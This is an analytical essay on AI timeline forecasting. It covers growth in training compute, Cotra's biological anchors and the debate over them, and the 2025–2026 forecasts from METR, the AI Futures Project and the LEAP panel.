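AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Grok 4 took a billion times as many, less than thirteen years later. That is average growth of about fivefold a year, the same rate Epoch AI reports for the largest language models since 2020.

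Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that training compute grew faster in the early years of deep learning and that growth slowed beyond about 10²² operations. One possible reason is that researchers could at first add more graphics cards, but later needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. If computation grows fivefold in the same time, each dollar buys 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4, times as much computation as the year before. That is a doubling roughly every two years, which anyone who knew Moore's law could have expected.

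| Source of growth | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| Higher spending per training run | 3.5 times | 525 times |
| Training compute (the two combined) | 5 times | 3,125 times |

Higher spending pays for both more chips and longer runs. In an analysis that begins in 2018, Epoch AI found that each year developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, used 1.69 times as many of them, and trained for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth in training compute, additional chips 41% and longer runs 33%. Runs can't get longer indefinitely, because a developer who trains for years will finish with an outdated model. Epoch AI warns that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

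A forecaster who extended the old price curves would have predicted only a small part of the billionfold increase. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, computing per dollar would have grown about 85 times by doubling every two years, about 370 times by doubling every 18 months, and about 7,000 times by doubling every year, Moravec's fastest rate. If spending per run had stayed at its 2020 level, cheaper chips would not have made the training runs of 2025 possible until about 2042.

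AlexNet's designers trained it on two gaming graphics cards in about a week. By 2025, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Companies chose to spend this money because earlier models had worked, so nobody could have predicted the increase from chip prices alone.

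### Doing more with each operation

Developers have also learned to get the same performance from less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a training run achieves what one three times as large would have achieved the year before. Researchers multiply the amount of computation by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

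The threefold figure is much less certain than the fivefold one.

| Source | What it measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | training efficiency with data and model size held fixed | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI | computation needed to predict text equally well | 2.8 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3 times |
| MIRI | computation needed to match an ability that some model already has | 60 times |

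The second figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate using the prices companies charge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that both figures agree with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement between the two studies is less reassuring than it looks, because the first measured the computation needed to train models and the second measured the price of using them.

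The low estimate comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* by Gundlach, who also worked on *The Price of Progress*. The high one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The estimates partly measure different things, because a developer can catch up with an existing model by using better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement, and that changing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

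Forecasts that extrapolated computing power had always left out improvements in algorithms. Moravec used a fixed number for the computing power needed to match the brain, but the number of operations needed for any particular ability has been falling every year, at a rate specialists still disagree about.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra made the most ambitious attempt to repair the method. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she wrote a 169-page draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", and when someone could afford it. She explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that this meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

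Cotra first asked how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
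| Genome | training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same brain-sized network, tasks lasting up to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, tasks lasting up to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

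The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a small change has made a model better or worse. Predicting the next word provides this feedback almost at once, but learning to plan research might require finishing a long project first, so each lesson would take far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

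She then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until one training run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her combined estimate was about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

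This improved on Moravec's method because it accounted for the cost of training, better algorithms and higher spending, and it gave probabilities. But it also needed many more guesses.

### What Cotra got wrong

In her two-year update in 2022, Cotra gave several reasons for moving her median to 2040. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. She also thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could help build the rest. Models might learn this work from short tasks, which made long horizons, which require more computing, less important.

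Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the report with several more years of data and finds that Cotra predicted spending and computing prices fairly well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, estimating it at about 30% a year instead of 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, partly because researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI. She also warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

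Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Suppose AI in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute to reach the target, which is about the gap Alexander has in mind. Closing that gap would take 22 years at the rate Cotra assumed, until 2042, but only 12 years at the measured rate, until 2032.

More detailed models give similar dates. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI could speed up its own development, and its median forecast was 2043. John Crox later put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was good and that one wrong number made its forecast wrong.

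This probably overrates the method. The "measured" rate of 10.7 depends on an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress, and the other estimates of that progress give very different dates. With the same growth in computation, a trillionfold gap would close in 2036 at Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold, but would have closed in 2025 at MIRI's 60-fold.

Even with six more years of evidence, the same uncertainty makes it almost impossible to tell which anchor was right. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, it would have needed about 10²⁹ with the methods of 2020. That is below the central estimate of every anchor except the lifetime one, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. Gundlach's rate gives about 5 × 10²⁷, and MIRI's about 4 × 10³⁵. The anchors may have been roughly right or far too high.

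Cotra's actual forecast is also still open. Doubling the world economy every two and a half years would require growth of about 32% a year, and growth has not come close to that. Alexander and others count her median as wrong because they expect human-level AI to arrive well before 2050 and transform the economy soon afterward. They may be correct on both points, but the second is Hanson's old question about growth, which is still unresolved in 2026.

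### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021 in a long imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could graph computing power, he said, but they had no graph of knowledge and almost no information about the computing an AI would require, so they could not tell when the rising supply would meet the falling requirement.

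Yudkowsky thought that the brain's computation could not be used to estimate how much an AI would need, because an AI would use computation so differently. He made a comparison with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought that people would see the same problem with computation if they knew more about how intelligence works.

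Language models give this argument some support. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Moravec's estimate a person's brain performs about 10²³ operations by the age of thirty. Training GPT-3 took three times as many, yet the model was much less capable than an adult. It was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Yudkowsky did not think wide ranges or several anchors would help, because averaging irrelevant numbers produces another irrelevant number. He also expected Cotra's date to be too late, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power and over thirty years would probably find one she had not imagined. He noted that her median was thirty years away, exactly where Charles Platt had said in the 1980s that AI forecasts always fall.

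Yudkowsky's essay was better at explaining why a date might be wrong than at offering another. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that Yudkowsky gave few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

### Bounding instead of pinpointing

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms but thought the report's forecast was useful as a soft upper limit on how long AI would take. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model "acts as if" people will build AI by brute-force trial and error and as if computing power is the only serious obstacle. He thought neither assumption was likely to be true. But he reasoned that if a very wasteful method will be affordable by a certain date, somebody will probably have found that method or a cheaper one by then.

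Karnofsky himself estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. He said he could sympathize with estimates as high as 40% or 50% for 2036, but not much with higher ones.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quoted passages in which Cotra had made the same point about routes that need less computing power. Her reasoning did not require deep learning to succeed. He also disputed Platt's rule, noting that his own median was 40 years away and that other people took 15 years or less from the same report. If AI did arrive in the next few decades, he argued, "a few decades" would have been a good forecast for much of the recent past. By that standard, he found Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive.

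Yudkowsky disputed the upper limit because, he said, nobody knew whether the wasteful method would work at all. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level people then imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing design would probably succeed with far more computing power and decades of further work.

### Who was right?

Karnofsky was right about the design, because the strongest models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained in much the same general way. They went far beyond the level at which Yudkowsky expected progress to stop. It is also sensible to use Cotra's model to set an upper limit, although no one can test Karnofsky's date of 2060 for years. His reluctance to go above 50% for 2036 already looks too cautious.

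If current expectations are correct, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error. He also identified its source. Cotra's worst estimate was her rate of algorithmic progress, which stood for human knowledge in her model. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could draw that graph, and estimates of the rate still range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Identifying the source was a more important success than his guess about the date, because it explains why a careful forecaster with good data on prices and spending could still miss by decades.

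People disagree more about whether Yudkowsky was also right to expect a new method. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which improve their answers by doing more computation while they work on a problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that this is exactly the kind of change he had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, partly because the models did more of their reasoning after training.

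Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm, and one commenter pointed out that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Their view is more convincing as a description of the technology, since reasoning models are still large language models with extra training. But the change counts against Cotra's model, which measured only training compute and so did not account for it.

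Cotra's use of nematodes led to a similar argument. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares her to an economist who gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two possibilities might cancel out in the average, but a prime minister would still be wise to doubt the rest of the report. Alexander replies, in effect, that removing the strangest anchors hardly changes Cotra's date. That shows the nematodes barely affected the forecast, but it doesn't show that the remaining comparisons with the brain were any better, and neither side has a way to check.

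### Errors that cancelled

Moravec and Kurzweil were right that AI needed vastly more computing power and that people would find good methods once they had it. They had little evidence for this, since nobody measured scaling laws until much later. Their dates are harder to defend, because the AI of the 2020s did not depend on $1,000 computers with the processing power of a human brain.

Moravec's $1,000 machine, at 100 trillion operations per second, performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Training Grok 4 took 160,000 times as many. If Moravec had required a $1,000 machine to complete that training in a year, he would have needed 17 more doublings of computing power per dollar. At two years per doubling, his hardware date would have moved from 2025 to about 2060.

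The companies that built the models spent hundreds of thousands of times Moravec's budget, which removed the delay. The two factors match because somebody had to pay for every operation. His date looks good because he left out both the largest cost and the money that covered it. His argument does not explain why investors were willing to pay in the 2020s rather than twenty years later, or why that much training was enough.

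Bostrom and Legg depended less on this kind of luck, because they looked at the fastest supercomputers and did not assume that AI would arrive only once machines were cheap. Legg also estimated separately when the algorithms would be ready. That estimate was still a guess, but including it makes his reasoning the closest of the four to what happened.

Cotra corrected Moravec's most serious omission by including the computing power needed for training. She also allowed for rising budgets, but assumed slower algorithmic progress than seems to have occurred. Her model is more complete than Moravec's, but its date will prove less accurate than his unless transformative AI takes much longer than most forecasters now expect.

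## Timeline forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters now start from a measurement of what AI systems can already do and ask how long it must keep improving. They most often use METR's time horizon, measured at either 50% or 80% reliability. Few now start from the computing power of the brain, as Cotra did in her biological anchors report.

### Extending the curve of task lengths

To turn time horizons into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that would be enough.

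The doubling time is the best measured of these. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period, almost the same as with an earlier set of tasks. But for models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131. The horizon would grow nearly sevenfold a year if it doubled every 131 days, compared with less than fivefold at 165 days.

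The current horizon is less certain than the doubling time. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the horizon grows exponentially, an error of that size moves the forecast date by only about five months at the recent pace. Exponential growth is also why Moravec could misjudge the brain's computing power tenfold and still name roughly the right decade.

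Nobody has measured how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer. METR's data cannot show this, so each forecaster has to guess.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes that guess openly. The project is a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It forecasts several milestones:

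- Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is more than human-level AI and close to superintelligence.

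In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The table shows how each change affects a simple exponential extrapolation that starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counts a work year as 2,000 hours.

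| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work year | October 2029 | January 2031 |
| Three work years | April 2030 | October 2031 |

Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, earlier than all four dates, because the project's model allows the doublings to get faster. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. People disagree strongly about how much faster the doublings will get, and an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

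They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 today and must reach 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Today's uplift is hard to measure, though. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which would move the date to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, which is probably an underestimate and would move the date to May 2029.

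Each of the three forecasters then adjusted the model's results by judgment.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same model and definition, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland widened his range partly to allow for mistakes in the model, because his instinct to do so with an earlier version had turned out well.

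Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward the dates they already believed, a bias Muehlhauser had also suspected in himself.

Three months later, the model's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI progress proved too low. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters then concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and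 they gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

Several of their extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. But few runs matched, so this date comes from unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. It also relies on METR's estimate, which was very rough.

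### Grading *AI 2027*

The project is better known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which companies automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, though people often mistake it for their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written at the time by one of them, gave Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and other members' medians as ranging into the early 2030s.

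Like Kurzweil, they graded themselves, but more harshly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the speed of each measurable trend with its speed in the scenario, so that 100% meant exactly on schedule. Overall, the trends moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The components varied greatly:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
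| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the project published, which contained an error. Readers saw the published curve, so 66% is the fairer grade for the forecast, while the 104% figure is more useful for judging the model.

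The overall figure also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by prediction category gave 58% to 66%, and averaging individual predictions gave 75%. A note in July 2026 put the pace nearer 75%, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. The newer grades are not directly comparable with the first because the forecasters removed some old predictions, including the inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores.

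At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Adjusting the dates this way assumes that the rest of the scenario is correct. The grades so far cover revenue, benchmarks and computing, but not the scenario's boldest claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within months, which has yet to be tested.

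### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is repeatedly surveying the same AI specialists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public over three years in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute can therefore track how each person's views change, which was not possible with the older surveys of researchers.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

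- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

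The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is crude because the two medians may come from different people. A footnote also describes the question differently, as the first year a system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description requires higher performance but allows more exceptions.

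The panel's own opinion determines the answer to the question, whereas most old forecasts had no agreed way to be judged. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2035, and expects the panel to be slow and reluctant to agree that it has arrived, should answer with a later year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was revised after readers noticed a related confusion. An early question asked what share of panelists would later choose each of three scenarios, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is.

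The short-range forecasts were outdated almost immediately. Experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching eight hours from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would take until about March 2027 at METR's recent rate. The experts either doubted the trend or did not calculate what it implied.

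### One panel, two dates

The same experts therefore expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI to arrive by 2050. The dates differ only because the forecasts require the AI to do different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists more events that people call the end of a timeline, including the moments when humans no longer take part in AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

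| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | median January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability | median 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

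The choice of definition can easily add twenty years to a forecast, so a headline that gives only a date for "AGI" leaves out most of the information. Definitions do not explain every difference, however, since Kokotajlo and Lifland were more than two years apart on the same milestone. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, though none seemed especially reliable.

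### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggested that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

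He also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he had forecast that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal LEAP forecasts, three were inside his range or seemed likely to be, and the other two were far too slow. He said this was because he had placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

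The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

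His ranking probably gets the direction right, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. The ranking is weaker evidence about who will be right about AGI, because many of the questions concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and AI has improved fastest, and the same few models produced most of the surprises. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Superforecasters may also have adjusted, since their LEAP dates were earlier than the experts' by spring 2026.

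How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Some forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. Respondents to one survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the result was 81%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Anyone reviewing forecasts that month could have concluded that the optimists should expect slower progress.

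### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2026, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought the chance was more than 50%.

They disagreed mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario, better AIs do better research, which produces still better AIs, and the loop continues through many large improvements even though the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress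 would then probably accelerate a great deal.

Good assumed that the loop would continue, and Turing had asked what would decide whether it did. The new evidence only partly helps answer that question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that an explosion will follow. METR's findings moved him strongly toward the first and moderately toward the second. A twofold acceleration with no sign of a computing shortage rules out the view that extra research labor is nearly useless without more computers, but a shortage could still come later, when AIs have many more ideas than they have computers to test them on.

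Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected superintelligence in 2027.

The outcome in 2029 will not do much to settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before then is taken as 50%, compared with Erdil's 20%, an explosion would favor Kokotajlo by 2.5 to one, and its absence would favor Erdil by 1.6 to one. It would be more informative to measure whether AI research keeps accelerating while computing grows slowly.

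### Old weaknesses, better records

| Approach | Measured trend | Link from trend to outcome | Range | Interim checks | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task lengths | yes | none given | for each measurement | each new model | clear for tasks, none for human-level AI |
| AI Futures Project's model | several | explicit but partly guessed | 10th to 90th percentile | about every quarter | based on what a company would prefer |
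| *AI 2027* | several | a detailed story | one path, with medians given separately | many dated predictions | clear for the numbers |
| LEAP | optional | differs between panelists | quartiles | repeated surveys | a vote of the panel |
| Erdil and Kokotajlo | none agreed | the software-only loop | one probability each | predictions for 2027 | loosely worded |

By these standards, the current forecasts are much better than those of the 1960s. Simon had no measured trend, and Good gave only a rough probability.

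Forecasters still treat benchmarks as measures of general ability, as Simon did when he extrapolated from theorem proving and puzzles. They now extrapolate from software tasks that a computer can mark. Companies train models heavily on such tasks because automatic marking makes the training easier. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which have no answer key. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across useful work. If some essential part of research has a horizon a thousand times shorter than coding's, it is ten doublings behind, or about three and a half years at the recent rate.

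Kokotajlo's change to the required horizon also resembles Moravec's changes to his estimate of the brain, although Moravec raised his threshold as computers approached it and Kokotajlo lowered his when a model impressed him. Either change may have been correct, but a forecaster who can move the threshold can make a forecast fit almost any result.

Shared evidence is another familiar problem. The AI Futures Project, Davidson and others all shortened their timelines within days of the same METR report about one company, Anthropic. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. If METR's estimate is too high, these forecasters will all be wrong for the same reason, as were the many who relied on Moravec's estimate of the brain.

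### Forecasts that people act on

Forecasters now get feedback much faster, so they can discover which of their assumptions was wrong while they still remember making it. The 1972 respondents waited fifty years for a result, while the LEAP panelists had one within weeks. The AI Futures Project used its model to make a prediction in August and had to explain a serious miss in November.

Quick feedback can also lead forecasters to overreact. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028. By the end of that year, his median for an Automated Coder, which is an earlier milestone, was late 2029. By August 2026, his Automated Coder median had moved to November 2027. Mowshowitz thought the November revisions went in the right direction but worried that some people were taking them too far, and he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also complained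 that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

Companies have begun to tie commitments to the quantities that forecasters extrapolate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress from before it contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, and Cotra thought, from reading METR's report, that it already had. Measuring the trend can therefore affect the trend by changing what the company does next.

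The AI Futures Project wants its forecasts to persuade people to slow AI development. In its November update, it called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A forecast that persuades people to slow down may turn out wrong as a result, so since August the project has forecast only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is sensible, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If companies slow down in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, nobody will be able to tell from the date alone whether the forecast was too early or the warning worked.
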